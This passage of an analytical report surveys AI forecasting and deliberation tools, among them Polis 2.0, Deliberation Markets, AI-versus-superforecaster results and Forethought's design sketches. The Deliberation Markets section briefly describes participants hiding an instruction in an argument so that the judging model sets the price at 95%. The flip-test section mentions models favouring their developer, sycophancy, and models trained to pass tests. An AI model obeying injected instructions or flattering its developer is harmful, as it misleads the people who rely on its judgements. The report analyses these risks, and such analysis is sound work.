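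The benchmark is better at flagging possible problems than at showing that a model has none. If a new model moved opinion sharply against the polls on a subject where its developer had a financial interest, that would be a good reason to read the conversations. The test can be repeated with each new generation of models, as long as someone pays for new human polls. FLF helped fund the first round, along with the Institute for Humane Studies and a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute and FIRE.

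### Polis 2.0: looking for agreement in a crowd

DeliberationBench takes its proposals from earlier polls, while in Polis the participants write most of the proposals. Each person can submit a statement of under 140 characters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Polis*, and vote on other people's statements. Participants can't reply to each other, which keeps them from starting arguments. The Taiwanese government has used Polis many times to consult the public.

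The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Software compresses the table into a map where people who vote alike are close together, divides the map into groups, and looks for statements that win agreement in every group. X's algorithm looks for something similar but places each rater along a line instead of in a group. Groups are easier to describe to a minister, but they can mislead because the software draws boundaries even when opinion varies gradually.

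Language models could take over much of the work around the votes. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues from Anthropic and the team that makes Polis considered using them to facilitate conversations, moderate statements and summarise results. Colin Megill, a co-author, then worked on Polis 2.0 during the fellowship.

*Polis 2.0*, a presentation by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes how the team tested the new version in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans about AI. The team supplied about 150 initial statements, and participants added about 1,000 more. Human moderators removed another 300. Participants cast 87,317 votes, an average of 77 each.

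The software divided the participants into two groups. The larger, with 773 people, contained more Democrats and independents, wanted many kinds of AI regulation, and worried about what AI was already doing to people. The smaller, with 273 people, was more Republican, more hopeful about AI, and somewhat more concerned about government overreach. Both groups agreed that social media should label AI-made posts, that deepfakes make it harder to believe what you see online, and that children need to learn how to think about things before they use AI. Both also wanted regulation in the next ten years to prevent misuse of AI, protect privacy, and keep AI development ethical.

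The presentation also includes part of a consensus statement about jobs. According to one clause, a company replacing people with AI should at least help them retrain or give them fair severance. A small number follows each clause, apparently a reference to the participant's statement behind it. If so, readers can check whether a summary attributes views to participants that they didn't express, which is a common worry when a language model writes the summary.

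### How much the agreement is worth

The survey shows that a fairly broad sample of Americans can find statements about AI that both groups support. This is useful to a politician who believes that voters are hopelessly divided over AI. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, the survey also gave participants some control over the agenda.

But people can agree with the most popular statements without committing to much. Someone who wants a licensing agency and someone who wants existing courts to handle complaints can both agree that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse, though they would disagree over a bill. The statement on severance is more informative because somebody would have to pay for it. A tougher survey would attach a cost to each proposal or make participants choose between two popular ones.

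Some of the agreement may also rest on few votes. The roughly 1,150 statements received an average of about 76 votes each, of which only about 20 would have come from the smaller group. If 15 of those 20 people agree, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way. Polis does not spread votes evenly, so the best-known statements may have many more votes and others fewer.

The sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. The presentation lists the participants as 63% white and 47% non-white, which adds up to 110%, so it either counts some people twice or contains a mistake. These problems would not overturn a result as broad as support for labelling AI-made posts, but they matter for close results and for any claim about what Americans in general think.

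The team used the survey to try the method on a real subject, but the survey did not test whether the method improves anything. The team does not report comparing Polis 2.0 with an ordinary poll or the older version, or measuring whether people understood the other group better afterwards. It also does not describe a decision that the results changed.

### Deliberation Markets: paying people for their reasons

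Polis records what people agree with but not why, and prediction markets also leave out people's reasons. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. A health minister who sees the estimated chance of a DNA synthesiser accident rise from 10% to 25% can tell that someone is worried, but not what that person knows.

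Siddarth Srinivasan, a researcher at Harvard, worked on the theory behind a remedy before the fellowship. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) point out that no known mechanism rewarded people for explaining their beliefs. They suspect this is because standard models assume each person's evidence is separate from everyone else's, which makes explanations unnecessary.

A small example shows how much that assumption matters. Three analysts each start at 50%, look at some evidence and arrive at 70%. If they looked at three independent pieces of evidence, a fourth person combining their forecasts should multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3), which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three read the same report, the answer is still 70%. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the fourth person needs to know the analysts' reasons to tell which answer is right.

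In a Deliberation Market, participants submit written reasons instead of just buying or selling. A language model rates how convincing each argument is and moves the price accordingly. Earlier proposals for markets with explanations needed a person to judge every explanation, which a language model can do quickly and cheaply.

The market then has to pay people for good arguments. One established approach rewards each participant for how much they improved the forecast, measured here by squared error, as in the Brier score. Suppose the price is 40% and Ines's argument leads the model to raise it to 55%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.36 to about 0.20, and Ines gains 0.16 points. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.30, and she loses 0.14. On average she profits only if the true chance is above 47.5%, halfway between the old price and the new one. An eloquent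 argument that pushes the price away from the truth should therefore cost its author money in the long run.

### Ways to cheat the market

This protection is incomplete, because a participant can profit from other people's mistakes. Suppose Ines has private evidence that makes the event almost certain. She could present it at once. Or she could begin with a misleading argument, wait for Karl to build on it, and then reveal what she knows. If the event happens, the payments are:

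| | Price moves | Ines's points |
|---|---|---|
| *Honest:* Ines reveals her evidence | 40% to 90% | **+0.35** |
| *Bluff:* Ines misleads the model | 40% to 30% | −0.13 |
| Karl builds on her argument | 30% to 15% | (Karl loses 0.23) |
| Ines reveals her evidence | 15% to 90% | +0.71 |
| **Total for the bluff** | | **+0.58** |

The bluffer earns more because the extra money comes from Karl. The bluff fails if Karl distrusts the argument or if someone else reveals the evidence first. A bluffer in an ordinary prediction market can only move the price, but here she can also give people a plausible reason to follow her.

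Participants could also manipulate the model. They could hide an instruction in an argument to set the price at 95%, or learn which phrases sway the model and use them to exaggerate weak evidence. A manufacturer that wants the ministry to underestimate the danger might accept losing a few thousand points to keep the price low while the minister decides.

Research on ordinary forecasting tournaments suggests that a model can usefully judge arguments. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found that automated measures of a written explanation help predict whether the forecast will be accurate. The measures identified weak forecasters better than they identified the best ones, and a forecaster's past accuracy was a better predictor than the quality of their explanations. Human judges did worse than the automated measures and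 gave too much weight to length. A model may therefore be better at keeping a bad argument from moving the price than at judging how far an excellent one should move it.

Another experiment had language models read one another's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of different models that shared the same information reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by about 4% across 202 questions. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The experiment had no market or human traders, but it suggests that a Deliberation Market might do better with several different models as readers than with one.

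Deliberation Markets itself exists only as a demonstration. Srinivasan does not appear to have published any results on whether its prices are more accurate than an ordinary market's or how often people manage to manipulate it. A first test could be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign traders to the two kinds of market, give both the same hundred questions, and compare the Brier scores once the answers are known. They could also pay a few participants in each market to mislead the others, and measure how long the price takes to recover.

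## Coefficient Giving's call for forecasting and reasoning tools, and the closing of its fund

On 19 December 2025 Coefficient Giving announced in its newsletter that it had opened a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, enough for 8 to 100 projects at its typical grant size of $100,000 to $1 million.

Coefficient Giving would judge a proposal on how likely it was to succeed and how much it could then improve high-stakes decisions. Applicants could point to a realistic budget, a method that had worked on a similar problem, or relevant experience, such as a degree in statistics, a popular app or a good record as a forecaster. The funder welcomed but did not require evidence that decision-makers wanted the tool. That looks questionable in hindsight, because critics of forecasting complain mainly that it doesn't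 change decisions. The funder also preferred nonprofits and set a higher bar for companies and individuals, which looks questionable too, because companies soon built some of the most accurate AI forecasters.

### What the money was for

The forecasting half of the call covered probability forecasts that require judgement, such as the chance that a treaty will collapse. It mostly left out weather forecasting, financial trading and other work where statistical models can use large sets of past data.

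An *AI forecaster* answers such a question directly, while a *model builder* writes the reasoning as a small program. For the health ministry's DNA synthesisers, the program might multiply the number of machines by the share without screening software. An official who doubts one figure could change it and see how much the answer changes. Other tools would write *rationales*, explanations in ordinary language that make it easier to combine forecasts made from different information. A virologist and a budget official could each get a version that suits them. Coefficient Giving also wanted software that writes forecasting questions in bulk, because public forecasting sites offer too few for training and testing AI forecasters.

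The reasoning half included many tests of models. An evaluator might hide false claims in a long document written to mislead, and count how many a model finds. The funder also wanted ways to score calibration when a model states no probability but expresses doubt by refusing to answer, deferring to a source or asking what the user means. Consistency tests would check for contradictions, such as a model rating licensing as safer than a voluntary code, and a voluntary code as safer than doing nothing, but not rating licensing as safer than doing nothing.

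The tools in this half included fact-tracers (the funder's name for provenance tracers) and *arbitrators*, which help opposing sides communicate. An arbitrator has to state each side's view faithfully, so the funder proposed testing models on that too. Coefficient Giving said it would not be surprised if some of its best grants in this half went to ideas that were not on its list.

### Taking a vague question apart

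Coefficient Giving called question decomposition, the splitting of a vague question into measurable ones, "especially critical" for catastrophic risks.

Suppose the health minister asks, "What will be the overall effect of requiring screening software on every benchtop synthesiser?" An AI tool or a human analyst could break this down as follows:

1. Name the outcomes that matter. The minister wants to make misuse harder without setting back research.
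2. Find something countable that comes before each outcome. Misuse is too rare to count, so the analyst counts the machines that would carry out a dangerous request.
3. Split that number into parts: how many machines there are, how many run the software, and how often the software misses a dangerous request.
4. Give each part a date, a source and a rule for settling the answer. "Do laboratories comply?" becomes "Of 100 machines that inspectors pick at random in December 2028, how many will be running the current version?"
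5. Forecast each part twice, once with the requirement and once without it.

The forecasts might look like this:

| In December 2028 | With the requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share running current screening software | 85% | 30% |
| Share of test requests that the software misses | 10% | 10% |
| **Machines that would carry out a dangerous request** | **188** | **730** |

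With the requirement, 15% of machines have no current software, and the software fails on a tenth of the other 85%. Together these make up 188 of the 800 machines, or 23.5%. The requirement also leaves researchers with 200 fewer machines.

The breakdown also helps the ministry decide where to put its effort. If only half of laboratories comply, the number of open machines rises from 188 to 440. If laboratories comply as expected but the software misses twice as many requests, the number rises only to 256. The ministry should therefore prioritize inspections over perfecting the software.

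But a criminal needs only one open machine, so if one is easy to find among 188, cutting the number from 730 may hardly reduce the danger. The analyst should have asked how long a search would take. An AI forecaster could get every line of the table right and still mislead the minister because someone chose the wrong thing to count, and its accuracy score would not reflect that mistake.

### The fund closes

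Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it wrote in a notice added to the call that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The notice doesn't give a number.

The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving writes on the fund's page that it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure there or in the notice.

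A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the fund's closing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (12 March 2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. The whole call would have cost at most 1% of the 2025 total. Under a rule in the letter, the organisation should move money to wherever an extra dollar does more good, so that it does about as much in every fund. This could close a fund even in a good year.

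The chief executive also observed that new AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and subject experts had predicted, and that the superforecasters had recently done worse than the experts. These results reflected poorly on a method the fund had promoted for judging AI risks. They may have counted against the fund, but that is a guess.

Forecasting and AI for epistemics remained eligible for funding under a separate Coefficient Giving programme for courses, fellowships and conferences. CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised the programme on 19 March, and its notice, *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), lists both topics.

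### AI catches up with the superforecasters

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which was co-founded by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised the term "superforecaster". The research group Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. The test's "dataset" questions come from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, while its "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and more often concern one-off events.

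People disagreed widely about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. Early in 2026 superforecasters still led by 0.017 points on the Brier score, roughly a year of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match them in November 2026, give or take about a year. Superforecasters expected it to take slightly longer. Their median prediction, in a survey the institute published in February 2026, was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

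In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's program writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent information and discards anything stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

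Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, so even the best forecasters are, as Harford remarks, closer to guessing than to perfection. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

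Metaculus runs a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
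| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be moderately better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

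AI programs have also done well in open competition. They held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 22 August 2026, as de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since worked with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

### How good is the comparison?

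Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally forecast in teams and revise often, and earlier experiments found that teams did better. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

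The comparison favours the humans in one way, because it sets single models against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. A reader pointed this out when the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Metaculus contest avoids both problems because it matches two current teams. The near-tie in that contest makes the ForecastBench result much easier to believe.

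A more serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices, since ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median came close but didn't beat it either. Cassi's system also came close.

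This matters for the ministry because no market sets a price on whether laboratories will install screening software, so a forecaster that mostly repeats market prices would have none to use. AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May, which is somewhat reassuring.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut while the AI was below 90%, and the Fed did cut rates. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters were more skilled. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves a Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19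 if it doesn't, so it takes many such decisions to distinguish skill from overconfidence.

Some researchers have also claimed that AI beats superforecasters, based on tests that used questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, warns against relying on these claims because information about the outcome often leaks into the test. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contest don't have this problem.

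Coefficient Giving's call also covered AI-supported human forecasting, but none of these contests tests whether a person with an AI assistant forecasts better than either would alone. Good Judgment forecasts this way, using AI for everything from writing questions to drafting reports, always with people involved. It says that models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

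### Forecasts about what a policy would do

The minister mainly wants to know what would happen if the ministry acted, and AI is less proven on such conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

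Even a perfect conditional forecast can point the wrong way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a public scare over synthesisers. The ministry would very probably restrict the machines after a scare and probably not otherwise. Restriction cuts the chance of misuse by 40% in both situations:

| | Chance that the ministry restricts | Misuse if it restricts | Misuse if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scare (20%) | 90% | 6% | 10% |
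| No scare (80%) | 20% | 1.2% | 2% |
| **Plain conditional forecast** | | **3.7%** | **2.2%** |
| **Effect of the policy itself** | | **2.2%** | **3.6%** |

The plain conditional forecast is correct as a forecast, but it makes restriction look harmful because the ministry usually restricts the machines just after a scare. The last row keeps the chance of a scare at 20% under both policies, which shows how useful restriction really is.

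Alexander describes the same remedy. A forecaster can include every factor that might influence both the decision and the outcome, and make a forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters. The answer also can't be checked for real policies, so the institute plans to test AI on questions of cause and effect using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes. Nobody yet knows whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to forecasting the effects of government policy.

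Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, also do badly on AI progress, which they have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. It has since done so. A tool that matches superforecasters may therefore be least reliable on AI progress, the subject Coefficient Giving cares about most.

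### Did forecasting change any decisions?

Around the time the fund closed, a former top-ranked trader on the prediction market Manifold published *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The trader writes that effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that there should by now be cases where someone made "demonstrably better decisions" because of a forecast. The post compares forecasting with malaria charities, which can count the lives they have saved.

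The author suspects that forecasters became attached to a tool and then looked for problems to use it on. The author argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and software. Forecasting is also fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work. A similar worry came up years earlier in the discussion of *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, which announced the forecasting programme. One participant admitted to having been somewhat addicted to forecasting sites, and wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money as a sign that they provided something of value.

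The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, advised senior American national security officials and presented its work to government agencies. The chief executive said most of the details must stay confidential, but gave one example that outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, which, according to the reply, helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. Coefficient Giving cited the tournament when it announced those grants.

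Forecasts have probably influenced some decisions, but there is much less evidence that they improved those decisions. The public example involves a funder that already believed in forecasting and commissions research from the institute. A reader pointed out that superforecasters in the same tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, which the reader considered absurdly low. If the reader is right, companies that listened to the superforecasters may have made worse decisions. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree.

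The chief executive conceded that forecasting's impact "has been far from the dream I've long had for it". Forecasts still fit poorly with what decision-makers need, and they work best alongside detailed research that often doesn't exist. The chief executive thought the institute should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure. That comparison is fair, but evidence of the institute's influence is still lacking.

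Another commenter, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, suggested estimating the value of forecasting from how much of an organisation's money passes through teams that use forecasts, and how often the forecasts change what those teams do. Suppose that organisations spending $100 billion a year use forecasts for 10% of it, that the forecasts redirect 5% of that, and that the redirected money does 20% more good. The gain would be $100 million a year, about as much as the critic says the movement has spent in total. If the organisations use forecasts for only 0.1% of their spending, the gain falls to $1 million. The commenter knew of organisations with budgets that large, but expected most of those interested in forecasts to do nothing substantial with them. The critic distrusted any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a huge sum.

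### Would the grants have made a difference?

The fund may have closed because AI was improving so fast that the grants had become unnecessary. This explanation is convincing for work on forecasting accuracy. Coefficient Giving aimed to reply to applicants within six to eight weeks and then examine the promising proposals in depth, so few projects could have started before April 2026. Even a six-month project starting then would have finished in October, three months after the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up.

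Businesses were already paying for the development of AI forecasters. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes an AI forecaster as usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with scaffolding for research. One start-up founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A developer with the prospect of such returns doesn't need a grant, and funding another AI forecaster would probably have sped up development by almost nothing.

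General progress wasn't the only cause. Harford puts models without special tuning at just over 61 on ForecastBench, below the general public. Alexander thinks general models are only about six months behind specialised ones. They may disagree partly because their comparisons allow different amounts of searching and other scaffolding. If scaffolding still adds that much, somebody had to build it, but a company was likely to do so.

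Fast progress in AI forecasting is a weaker explanation for cutting back the rest of the call. A better AI forecaster doesn't trace a statistic to its source or show whether a model's answers depend on how the user phrases the question. Coefficient Giving also already expected AI to match superforecasters soon when it published the call, so it didn't need to learn this between December and February.

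The other explanation is that forecasting's lack of users was a bigger problem than its lack of accuracy. This fits the move to other funds, where forecasting grants have to compete with other ways of reducing the same risks. It also fits the public debate, in which even forecasting's defenders wanted better links to decision-makers. But Coefficient Giving knew about this problem too, and had asked for rationales and question decomposition because an accurate number is often not enough. Since it hasn't explained the closure, outsiders can't tell whether it gave up on solving the problem or decided that other funds could solve it better.

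Cheaper forecasts may remove part of the obstacle. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and to let officials ask their exact questions and add confidential documents. The ministry could then get forecasts for twenty versions of its policy in an afternoon.

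A lower price won't help if officials ignore the answers. Officials could also lose what they learn by doing the work themselves, as with automated scenario planning. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. If the ministry buys its estimates, it should probably make officials write down their own first.

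## Forethought's 2026 designs and the dangers of such tools

Forethought began publishing *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series describing tools it hoped somebody would build, while Coefficient Giving was still taking applications for its forecasting call. Owen Cotton-Barratt is the lead author. The set on collective epistemics is dated 25 December 2025, and most of the others followed in early 2026. Each sketch describes what a user would see, how software might produce it and what could stop it from working. The sketches report no tests, and Forethought warns that the most useful products could turn out quite different.

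### Community notes for any web page

Community Notes covers a fraction of the posts on one platform. Forethought would extend the idea to the whole web through the browser. The system takes in the page on the user's screen and where it appears, which indicates who is likely to read it. An AI system drafts a short note and a longer report with sources. A second model predicts whether a large majority of those readers would find the note helpful. If so, the browser shows the note beside the claim, and readers' ratings later correct the prediction.

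On X, an AI-written note stays hidden until people approve it, whereas Forethought's design could show a note based on a model's prediction, before anyone had rated it. The note might then appear before a false claim spreads, but people would check it only after publication.

Forethought estimates that covering one post takes about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and costs one to ten cents. For a post with 5,000 readers, even ten cents is 0.002 cents per reader. Forethought therefore expects winning adoption and trust to be harder than building the technology. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a review of research on such systems, reports that social media platforms are increasingly adding features modelled on X's. Reaching readers on the rest of the web is more difficult, because few site owners would welcome corrections on their pages and most readers won't look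 for a browser extension.

### Rhetoric highlighting

A page can mislead without containing anything false enough to attract a note. Rhetoric highlighting would catch smaller faults in the text a person is reading:

1. The software splits the text into claims, including ones that it only implies.
2. It fetches the passages that the text cites, along with background material.
3. Trained classifiers look for particular faults, such as selective quotation or a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.
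4. The software estimates how much each fault matters and leaves out flags that are minor, unclear or repetitive.

The reader sees coloured underlining with one-line explanations. A writer could run the same check on a draft.

Cost is a bigger obstacle here. In Forethought's example, someone reads 30 pages of 20 sentences each in an hour. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 3 million tokens. That would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay this for their morning news, though a ministry might pay it for a briefing that the whole cabinet will read.

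The software's judgement may be harder to fix than its cost. Suppose a security official writes, "These machines put a plague within reach of any graduate student." The software might flag "plague" as emotional language, while a virologist might accept that word and object to "any graduate student". Readers may also come to trust unmarked sentences, including false ones written in a calm tone. Forethought suggests a narrower first product, a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. That looks like a better place to start, because two people can usually agree on the answer.

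### Reliability tracking

A reliability tracker rates people and organisations. It collects their past public statements, picks out claims that can be checked, and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises. An AI model then compares facts with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the speaker did. The user sees a rating for each type of claim and can examine the evidence behind it.

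Suppose Marta Lind, an invented spokeswoman for the makers of DNA synthesisers, has made 60 checkable statements in three years:

| Type of statement | Checked | Held up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the industry | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Predictions | 12 | 5.5 | 46% |
| Promises | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The half point comes from a vague prediction that screening software would "soon be standard". Most new machines now have the software, but most machines in use do not. Forethought suggests scoring a vague claim by taking a weighted average of the scores for its plausible meanings, and weighting these two readings equally gives 0.5.

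The health ministry is deciding whether to accept Lind's promise that manufacturers will install the software voluntarily. She has kept only two of eight promises, which is a reason for doubt despite her overall score of 72.5%. Eight promises are too few to be sure, though, because that record is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 59%. The score for predictions also depends on how difficult they were, since Lind could have scored 100% by predicting only that the industry's annual conference would take place.

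She could improve her rating without becoming more reliable. If she made 40 more statements as safe as "our association has 14 members", her score for facts would rise to 95% and her overall score to 83.5%. Forethought would counter this by recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

The AI's own mistakes would cause more trouble. Suppose it misjudges 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones. It would mark about 1.8 of Lind's 36 true statements as false and correctly catch about 3.8 of the 4 false ones. Almost a third of its accusations would then be wrong, despite its 95% accuracy, and that share would be higher for a more honest speaker. Wrong accusations could get the tool's makers sued. Forethought itself raises the question of how they would avoid lawsuits, and its answer is a highly transparent method. It would also help to have a person check every statement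 the AI marks as false, which for Lind would mean checking about six statements instead of 40.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record costs anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars. It names firms that trade on companies' statements as possible early customers, and they might pay that. Getting ordinary voters to look at the ratings is harder.

### Provenance tracing

The provenance tracer, which follows a claim back through its citations, is the most ambitious of the five designs because the other tools could become parts of it. The full version would label each claim as new or repeated and as fact or opinion, and would lower a source's score for known conflicts of interest. It would store the results in a public database where people could endorse or dispute each link. A user would see either an expandable tree or a one-screen "trust digest". FLF calls its similar layered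 design an epistemic stack.

An AI answer without sources would count as weak evidence, which would give AI companies a reason to make their models' answers easier to check.

Errors build up along the chain. If the software gets 95% of links right, it will get every link right in only 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains. Forethought also worries that the system may be useful only once it is large and complete. Until then, its builders would have few users to tell them which early choices were mistakes. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a tool that separates documents into claims, and making sure the parts can later work together.

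### Tests of epistemic virtue

The last design in the set tests AI models. An evaluator might describe a safety lapse and ask a model to rate its seriousness out of ten, naming the model's developer in one version and a rival in the other. If 200 such pairs averaged 5.1 for the developer and 6.3 for the rival, the model would be favouring its developer by 1.2 points. Forethought calls this a "flip test". The evaluator can also swap the user's apparent opinion to measure sycophancy.

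A flip test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. People may disagree about whether the lapse deserves a five or a six, but the company's name shouldn't change the rating. This makes flip tests one of the most practical ideas in the series. They can still miss a bias that affects both versions equally, such as treating every safety lapse as trivial.

Another test scores what Forethought calls "pedantic mode". Software extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from a model's answer and checks each one. The model loses points for a sentence that is true on one reading and false on another. The evaluators would publish the results as rankings that journalists could follow.

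The main unsolved problem is that developers may train models to pass the tests. A model could learn to treat familiar pairs of companies alike and remain biased elsewhere. Forethought would change the methods from time to time, which would make cheating harder but would also make scores harder to compare from year to year.

### Why speakers might become more honest

Forethought expects most of the benefit of these five tools to come from changes in how public figures behave. It describes a high-honesty equilibrium, in which people look into suspected lies and punish them, so public figures usually do better by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are unremarkable and politicians gain little from honesty. Each state tends to sustain itself, but Forethought thinks new technology could move a society from one to the other.

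This depends on how much support politicians lose when their lies are exposed. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a false claim if nobody exposes it, and loses 30 if somebody does. Lying then benefits the politician on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, so tools that raise the chance from 10% to 40% would make honesty the better choice. If voters care little and the politician loses only 2 points, lying remains the better choice until the chance of exposure passes 83%, and the same tools would not change that. The tools may therefore work worst in the societies that most need them, unless easier exposure also makes voters less forgiving.

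### Personal, strategic and group tools

In January 2026 Forethought described personal decision aids it called "angels-on-the-shoulder". One would recommend articles based on what the user still considers worthwhile days later. Others would tutor people, brief them before a decision, ask probing questions, or warn them before they send an angry email. Forethought concedes that dedicated tools may prove no better than ordinary chatbots, and says that the best strategy would then be to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

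The February set, on strategic awareness, includes forecasts as easy to get as search results, and software that reads a news story and suggests what the people in it stand to gain. It also includes scenario planning that is more automated than Deep Future, the prototype from FLF's fellowship. AI models would play the people and institutions involved, another model would act as "game master" and decide what followed from their choices, and the software would run the scenario hundreds of times. Forethought points out that any bias in the game master would affect everything that follows. Hundreds of runs could therefore agree only because the same model judged them all.

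Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers facilitation, negotiation, arbitration, networking, public oversight and the monitoring of agreements. In a negotiation, an AI delegate for each side would confide in a neutral AI mediator. Forethought acknowledges that this arrangement can't always be made safe for honest people. Mathematical results show that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, unless the parties give up many good deals. The oversight tool would compare an institution's internal records with its public statements. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

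### The same methods can persuade

A system that can find the most relevant facts for a minister can also find those most likely to change the minister's mind. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (also known as *AI for Epistemics*) warns of tailored propaganda and floods of readable reports meant to distract people.

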